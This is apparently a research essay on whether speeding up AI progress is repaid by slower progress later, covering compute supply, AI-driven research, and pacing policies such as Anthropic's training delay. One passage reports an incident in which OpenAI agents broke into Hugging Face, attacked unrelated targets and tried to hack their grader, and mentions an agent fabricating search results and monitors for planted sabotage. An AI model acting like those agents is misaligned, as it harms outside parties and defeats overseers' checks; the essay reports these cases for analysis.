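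The companies' finances are already strained. Fitzgerald calculates that the four companies' free cash flow, the money left after paying for operations and investments, fell from $209 billion to $62 billion in a year. It was negative at three of them in the latest quarter. Vanguard forecasts that hyperscalers' spending will reach $1.1 trillion in 2027 and then stay between $1.1 trillion and $1.2 trillion until 2030. If that is right, spending will nearly stop growing after 2027.

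But demand for AI seems to be growing faster than the computing power to supply it. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimated how much text the world's most advanced Nvidia chips could produce if they all ran the same large model. This capacity was growing about 3.4-fold a year, while demand seemed to be growing about tenfold. If supply and demand were equal today and both trends continued, demand would be almost three times supply after one year and more than eight times after two.

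The demand estimate is uncertain. It relies partly on counts of tokens processed by Google and other providers, which don't show how large the models were, and cheaper models could meet some of the demand. Supply may also be growing faster for some kinds of work. In November, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that capacity to run agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for raw computing power. Even so, the price of renting AI chips rose by about 30 percent in early 2026, which is good evidence of a shortage because older chips normally get cheaper.

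The overhang argument depends partly on whether an early speed-up also raises the limits sooner. Over the next two or three years it mostly can't, because new factories wouldn't be ready in time. Extra enthusiasm in December 2026 would mainly raise prices and bring purchases forward, so its r would be positive over that period. Over a longer period, it could lead chipmakers to build factories sooner. If those factories open before AI becomes dangerous, the speed-up may be permanent or even grow.

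New methods, by contrast, let developers do more with the chips they have. Developers who can't get enough chips have a strong reason to look for such methods. If they would soon find one anyway, publishing it early makes little lasting difference and r is high. Otherwise, publishing it during a shortage gives them an advance they couldn't quickly buy, and r is lower.

### When AI does much of the research

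Revenue now creates a powerful feedback loop in AI progress by paying for more computing power. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's annualized revenue rose from $13 billion to over $40 billion in the year to August 2026. Anthropic's grew from $1 billion to $9 billion in 2025 and more than tripled in the next quarter. Anthropic paid almost $10 billion for computing power and infrastructure between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI. But companies still have to spend this money on scarce chips, while AI that does research can speed up progress without waiting for a new chip factory.

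Epoch AI found that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, was recently doubling about every month. Researchers may waste some of that use, so it doesn't directly measure useful work. METR's assessment of Anthropic is more direct evidence. METR found that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI.

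These figures give a rough idea of how far r might have fallen. If nobody else would have found a method, and progress doubles in speed before AI becomes dangerous, then k is 1 and r is 0.5 when AI contributes nothing to the doubling. If better AI causes 80 percent of the doubling, measured on a logarithmic scale, the gain grows to 2^0.8, or 1.74, times its original size, and r is 1 − 1.74/2, or 0.13. This calculation applies one company's uncertain figures to the whole field, but it shows how AI's contribution to progress could remove most of the clawback without making r negative.

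Better agents might make r negative, because agents increasingly do the research. Suppose a new design advances AI in general by one day but helps research agents so much that 2.5 times the original gain remains once progress is twice as fast. Then r is 1 − 2.5/2, or −0.25. In 2023 Christiano considered agents an especially good case for clawback because few people were working on them, but by late 2026 they may be one of the worst cases.

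In Christiano's formula, the net value of a one-day speed-up is r·v − 1, where r is the number of later days gained and v is how many days now one later day is worth. With r at −0.25 and v at 2, the result is −1.5, equivalent to losing a day and a half now. The loss grows to two days if v is 4 and to three and a half if v is 10. More valuable later days strengthen the argument when r is positive but weaken it when r is negative, because the speed-up then uses up some of those days too.

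Christiano considered part of this problem. He expected AI to do much of the intellectual work later on, and thought this would make late days more valuable but also harder to win back. He believed the two effects would cancel. They can cancel as long as r stays positive. If r falls from 0.5 to 0.25 while v rises from 2 to 4, their product is still 1 and the net value is still zero. But if r falls to −0.25, no increase in v can make up for it.

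AI research could still run into limits. Experiments need chips, and research agents compete with paying customers for them. According to a summary on the website Globaia, METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration in the next year, but its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the study. If experiments become the bottleneck, more research agents will add little, and the benefit of a better agent design will shrink over time instead of growing.

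For agent design, r is probably now well below 0.5, because the field is no longer neglected and agents contribute to research. The evidence that r is negative is weaker. For a method that several laboratories are about to discover anyway, r could still be close to 1, though publishing the method would also bring little benefit.

### How to measure r

Researchers could learn about k by recording when different laboratories independently find the same method. If others regularly find an equivalent of a published method within three months, most of the method's gain would soon have come without publication. Laboratories know these dates even when they keep the methods secret, and an auditor could collect the dates and publish only the typical delay.

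Economists could test whether an event adds investment or only brings it forward by comparing spending forecasts made just before and after it. Suppose a launch raises next year's forecast by $20 billion. If forecasts for later years fall by a total of $20 billion, investors are bringing spending forward. If those forecasts also rise, the launch is attracting new money. Analysts already publish such forecasts several years ahead, but economists would have to separate the launch's effect from that of other news in the same week. Orders for new factories and chip-making equipment would show whether the effect reaches the supply of chips.

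Laboratories could test the effect of AI on research directly by giving similar teams the same research problems and amount of compute, but letting some use the newest agents while limiting others to agents from six months earlier. Repeating the test with twice as much compute would show whether chips are the bottleneck. If the newest agents help a great deal even when compute is scarce, r for agent design is more likely to be negative.

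Anthropic's delay of its next large training run, announced in November 2026, offers another test. If a six-week delay makes later models arrive three weeks late, half the lost time has been recovered, so r is 0.5. If they arrive six weeks late, r is 0, and if they arrive nine weeks late, r is −0.5. Nobody can observe when those models would otherwise have appeared, so Anthropic would have to write down its expected dates before the delay begins. Training schedules often slip for other reasons, so a reliable estimate would require several such delays.

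## Whether time gained later is worth more than time lost now

Even if slower progress later makes up for part of a speed-up, the speed-up is worthwhile only if the later time is valuable enough. In Christiano's formula, v, the value of a later day measured in days now, must be greater than 1/r, where r is the number of days gained later for each day lost now. If r is 0.5, a later day must be worth more than two days now. If AI's help with research has lowered r to 0.13, a later day must be worth more than about 7.7 days now.

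Christiano guessed that v was about 2 for technical safety work and possibly much higher for policy. Nobody has measured v, but the four years since ChatGPT's release offer some evidence.

### Learning from stronger models

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) explained why, in September 2026, he wanted to slow down, although he thought the idea had "made little sense" in 2023. The models of 2023 couldn't act coherently as agents and weren't capable of significant deception or cyberattacks. Slowing down to work on their alignment seemed to him like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He called the models of 2026 an "almost endless gold mine of insight". He believed that if slowing down gave developers an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability, they could greatly reduce the risk by spending that time on alignment.

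He gave no numbers, but his comparison implies a high v. If an extra year in 2023 would have cut the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, and an extra year now would cut it by 2 points, then v is 20, and a speed-up in 2023 was justified if r is above 0.05.

An incident from the summer of 2026 shows what researchers can now study. A swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei wrote that the agents attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the program that graded them. The agent that Barnes described in 2023, by contrast, made up search results and tended to delete its own files. Researchers then could imagine agents conspiring, but they had no agents capable enough for them to observe it.

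Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, made a similar argument from history in 2023. Before GPT-3, she wrote, alignment researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to study, and their theories and toy experiments achieved very little. She expected a pause to bring back those conditions. But she also listed RLHF among the field's successes. Christiano and his colleagues began developing it in 2017, three years before GPT-3, so researchers did learn something important from weak systems. One of her critics argued that the theorists may have failed because alignment is hard, in which case experiments on strong models may fail too.

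Some safety work may also depend more on the total number of years than on the strength of the models. A 2025 post, *Anthropic, and taking "technical philosophy" more seriously*, raises the possibility that alignment needs 10 to 30 years of research that extra people can't speed up. A day in 2023 would then be worth as much as a day in 2030, so v would be only 1. Strong models may also become less informative, since the UK AI Security Institute found in December that they were getting harder to monitor.

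Amodei is probably right that alignment experiments are much more valuable now than in 2023, but that was a reason to move quickly then rather than now. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm as misaligned as OpenAI's could take over the entire internet. If so, the valuable late period has already begun, and Christiano's formula no longer supports speeding up.

### What a pause in 2023 could have achieved

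Amodei objected to the 2023 proposals on the grounds that nobody had a good use for the extra time. His objection works well against the best-known proposal, an open letter that asked laboratories to stop training systems stronger than GPT-4 for at least six months. Many people thought the companies would need longer than that to prepare their next big training runs anyway.

Some supporters of an international moratorium had a better answer. One of them argued in a 2023 online debate about pausing AI that governments needed the time to negotiate. Diplomats can begin before there is a deceptive model to study. Climate treaties can take a decade or more just to convene. Nuclear arms control talks between two countries take years to start and another three or four to produce a treaty.

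Amodei's own plan supports this reply. Its three steps are outside evaluators inside each company, coordination among democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian ones. At least the last two need governments. In June, he had complained in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that political institutions are slow, comparing them to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. Someone who believes governments are this slow should want to start negotiating early.

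The same is true of security. When Amodei announced in November 2026 that Anthropic would delay its next large training run, one of his main reasons was to protect the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy the model. Companies could have worked on that protection in 2023, regardless of how capable their models were.

A single value of v therefore hides large differences between kinds of work, since v may be very high for experiments on deception but below 1 for a treaty. If a treaty takes five years, and a speed-up moves dangerous AI from five and a half years away to four and a half, the treaty comes too late, even if researchers learn a lot in the final months.

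The reply's weak point is that governments might have wasted the time, because few politicians in early 2023 had any experience of AI that would have persuaded them to negotiate.

### Competition near the end

When dangerous AI is close, companies also have the most to gain by ignoring what they learn. In a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei wrote that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He put their lead over Chinese models at no more than 6 to 12 months in most cases. A company that discovers a serious flaw may have to choose between fixing it properly and staying ahead.

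Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observed that Amodei was very worried about AI but not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thought Anthropic's strategy encouraged other companies to copy its safety practices but also to race towards superintelligence.

Slowing down may set companies back less than they fear. Parrack (2026) pointed out in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release had already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months. A steadier pace that avoided such setbacks might lose no time. He also estimated that the United States has nine times as much AI compute as China. A leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times as much as a Chinese counterpart, which he thought might let it do research 1.9 times as fast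 when their models are equally capable. It could then lose some of its lead and still keep up. This is a fairly good answer to fear of China, but it does little to stop American companies from racing one another.

Governments face a different problem, because legislatures don't speed up when AI progress does. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) worried that passing a bill may take longer than a generation of models lasts, and that a lot could go wrong between two quarterly safety reports. Suppose a bill takes 18 months to pass. If a new generation of models arrives every six months, three will appear in that time, and if progress doubles in speed, six will.

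### What governments and companies did after ChatGPT

The case for revealing AI early assumes that people use the warning. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and the table shows how long some of the main American responses took.

| Response | Date | Months after ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 takes effect | January 2026 | 37 |
| The US government takes Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days | June 2026 | about 42 |
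| AI company employees publish a letter on pacing | July 2026 | 44 |
| Amodei calls for pacing and Altman agrees | September 2026 | 45 |
| Anthropic announces a six-week training delay | November 2026 | 48 |
| New York's RAISE Act takes effect | January 2027 | 49 |

The California and New York laws mainly require developers to explain and report what they do. The Paypers describes both in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). California requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's law covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and gives them 72 hours to report. The fine for a first violation is at most $1 million. OpenAI earned that much about every 13 minutes in August 2026. The laws should help governments notice danger, but they do little to slow a company down.

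In the July letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies, including Pachocki of OpenAI and Kaplan of Anthropic, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI research. The letter had 1,134 signatories when Stan (2026) reported on it in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, and later had 1,171. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown. They wrote that the world still lacked such tools, so three and a half years of public experience with chatbots had not produced them.

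Company leaders then quickly made promises. Altman answered Amodei's September essay by agreeing "that we need to pace the frontier" and promising to admit independent evaluators too (Reece, 2026, *Pacing the frontier*). The heads of xAI and Google DeepMind also agreed within a day, though Nvidia's Jensen Huang had already opposed slowing down (Parekh, 2026, *'All Together Now' in AI*). By the end of November, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) noted that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence advocated similar steps for the whole industry.

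Federal policy was less consistent. The government had withdrawn Anthropic's models in June and then restricted access to OpenAI's, and in August Siegler described a White House plan to vet the strongest models before wide release. But on 19 November, President Trump told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management and that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", as Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations...* (November 2026). In 2025, politicians had also tried to block state AI regulation without passing a federal law in return. A later attempt could undo some of the states' preparation.

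Four of the six responses in the table came between June and November 2026. This supports Christiano's belief that a day is worth more to policy when AI is stronger. It also means ChatGPT's early release led to little government preparation in its first three years, although the laws that arrived in 2026 and 2027 might have come even later without the early release.

### How much time Anthropic's delay buys

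Anthropic's decision to move the start of pretraining for its next frontier Claude model from November to January is the clearest case of a company giving up time for safety without an incident forcing it to. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company was also moving more than 100 technical employees from teams that advance the frontier to work such as alignment. *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January.

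The delay may have very little effect on when dangerous AI arrives. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gave the AI Futures Project's estimate that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the rest of the company's research continues. Lifland thought this slightly too low. But even if the true figure is a week, the staff who changed jobs probably matter more than the delay.

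Another of Amodei's proposals would gain more time. He wants the law to make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build its successors. The group's median estimate was that such a rule would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version, which the group expected to delay the first milestone by about two weeks and the second by about four if the company kept it up throughout takeoff.

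Lifland's larger disagreement with Amodei is about how much time people need. Amodei hoped that an extra year or two would make a big difference, but Lifland thought they needed many years and wanted to pause AI research as soon as possible. If Lifland is right, gaining a year just before dangerous AI does not make up for losing several earlier ones, and much of Amodei's case against a slowdown in 2023 fails.

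### Responses to releases and to research

The record supports releasing systems more than publishing research on how to build them. OpenAI's GPT-3 paper and DeepSeek's paper on reasoning models mainly led other developers to build similar models. Broad public concern came only after ChatGPT, which anyone could use. None of the responses in the table was a reaction to a published training method.

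Events inside companies may have mattered even more than releases. Amodei said he changed his mind in 2026 because AI was speeding up AI research and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. The public did not learn of either by using a new product. The employees who signed the July letter were also worried about automated research, which they could see before outsiders could. A company can report incidents and measurements like these without explaining how to train a stronger model.

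This difference affects how much time a disclosure gains. Suppose that people prepare only for what they can see, and that a laboratory releases a striking product a year early, which brings dangerous AI six months closer. The public gets six more months to prepare after seeing the product but loses a year beforehand, when people would have done little. The early release helps only if a month after the product appears is more than twice as useful as a month before it.

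If the laboratory instead publishes an alarming test result a year early, and the date of dangerous AI hardly moves, the public gains almost a full year of warning. This benefit doesn't require slower progress later, but it does depend on whether people take a test result as seriously as they would a product. Altman's experience before ChatGPT suggests that many would not.

### Whether slowing down creates an overhang

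If time late in AI development is valuable, the obvious way to get more of it is to slow down at that stage. People who fear an overhang object that the delayed progress would then happen all at once.

Belrose made this case in 2023. She expected a realistic pause to restrict AI training but not the development of better chips, which have too many other uses. The amount of computation a dollar buys had been doubling every two and a half years, and at that rate it would grow 16-fold in ten years and 256-fold in twenty. Once governments lifted the pause, developers could use all that improvement to train larger models. She thought lifting it gradually would help but couldn't solve the whole problem, and that politicians might lift it suddenly. A commenter at AI Impacts explained that AI might be unusual because compute may keep getting cheaper during a pause, whereas progress in many technologies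 is limited by research on the technology itself, which a pause stops.

At Belrose's rate, the extra year or two that Amodei wanted would cut the price of compute by a factor of only 1.3 to 1.7. The jump could still be much larger if companies kept buying chips and improving their methods. With effective compute growing fourfold a year, developers who froze models for one or two years would have 4 to 16 times as much when they resumed.

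Leicht accepted part of this objection. He called it a blunder to halt AI and resume later in a worse position. According to *contra leicht on ai pauses*, a critical reply to one of his earlier essays, he counted today's small compute overhang among the reasons not to pause. He thought pacing was different because governments would choose how fast AI advances and could adjust the speed, which he compared to flattening a curve. In a comment reproduced in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Daniel Eth, who works on AI safety, compared pausing to stepping on a car's brakes, and pacing to not attaching a rocket engine that would take the car from 65 to 10,000 miles an hour.

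Whether pacing avoids an overhang depends on how governments do it. Leicht described three methods and wanted to combine them in sequence.

Governments could limit inputs, for example by capping the share of compute that a company uses to improve its models. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) suggested in *How to pace the US frontier* that companies might have to use at least 70 percent of their compute for outside customers and at least 25 percent for safety research that they publish, leaving at most 5 percent for everything else. The company in Larsen and Dean's earlier example uses 64 percent for capabilities research. If it were held to 5 percent and the limit were then lifted, it could multiply its capabilities research compute by about 13 without buying more chips. The limit would therefore create a large compute overhang even if every chip were in use.

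A safety gate stops development until a company meets a standard. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reported that Amodei wanted the law to block models above certain capability thresholds unless safety and security had also improved. If a company's chips and methods improve during a long wait at a gate, its models' capabilities can jump as soon as it passes.

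A speed limit prevents such a jump directly by restricting how much capability may rise in a given period. Chips and ideas may still accumulate, but developers can use them only gradually. However, the limit might collapse, perhaps because a rival country ignores it or a new government repeals it, and all the accumulated progress could then arrive at once. A speed limit is therefore the best answer to the overhang objection as long as someone can enforce it for years.

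Governments could also stop the inputs from accumulating. One forecaster modeled what would happen if compute for training and experiments stopped growing at the start of 2027. AI that can take over a company's coding arrived in 2039 instead of 2030, and the step from there to superintelligence took over five years instead of 1.33. When compute stopped growing in 2029 instead, automated coding arrived only about a year late, and the step to superintelligence took about four years. In this model, limiting compute slows takeoff, the opposite of what Belrose feared from a pause.

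Another participant in the 2023 debate suggested pausing only when a model fails a test for dangerous abilities. Researchers would then have a strong model to study, and clear evidence of danger might persuade governments to extend the pause. This participant thought an overhang was a real concern but less serious than continuing to develop a model that could plausibly be very dangerous. Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thought that regulating AI too little would do far more harm than regulating it too much, and that a society that stopped AI would probably start again. Her second point addresses the fear of a permanent ban, but an overhang would do its damage when development restarted.

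The six-week delay is too short to test most of this. But if Lifland's estimate is right, faster progress later will make up for around 94 percent of the delay. That supports Belrose's claim that a pause in training alone mostly postpones progress, which then catches up.

### How to tell whether the time was well used

A company that delays a model should write down beforehand what it intends to achieve. Anthropic could ask outside experts to try to steal a copy of a model in November and again in January, using similar methods and resources. It could also plant examples of sabotage in the work of its agents and record how many its monitors catch. If the results in January are no better, the six-week delay did little to improve safety, even if Anthropic delayed in good faith.

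Outsiders would also need to know that the delay was real. One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining a set of models and would now spend its compute on the next stage of their training. Another thought an employee would probably expose such a trick. An audited record of compute use would be more reliable than relying on an employee to do so, and the embedded evaluators could check whether the 100 employees stayed in their new jobs.

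A good sign would be that governments could act at short notice. Lifland and colleagues thought the United States could already force its companies to slow down with little preparation, but that more preparation would make this cheaper and more effective. Officials could run an exercise in which they choose a limit, measure a model's capabilities and audit a company's compute within a fixed number of days. If these steps still took months in late 2027, the year would have given governments little practical control.

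Researchers could also estimate v for safety work retrospectively, by listing the safety methods that laboratories rely on in 2026 and testing each one on models from 2020, 2023 and 2025. If most methods work on the 2020 models, people could have developed them without waiting for stronger AI, and v is low. If most fail on anything older than 2025, Amodei's comparison with bacteria is about right. The test would miss work that needs many years however strong the models are, so researchers would also have to record how long each method took to develop and how much of that time more staff could have saved.
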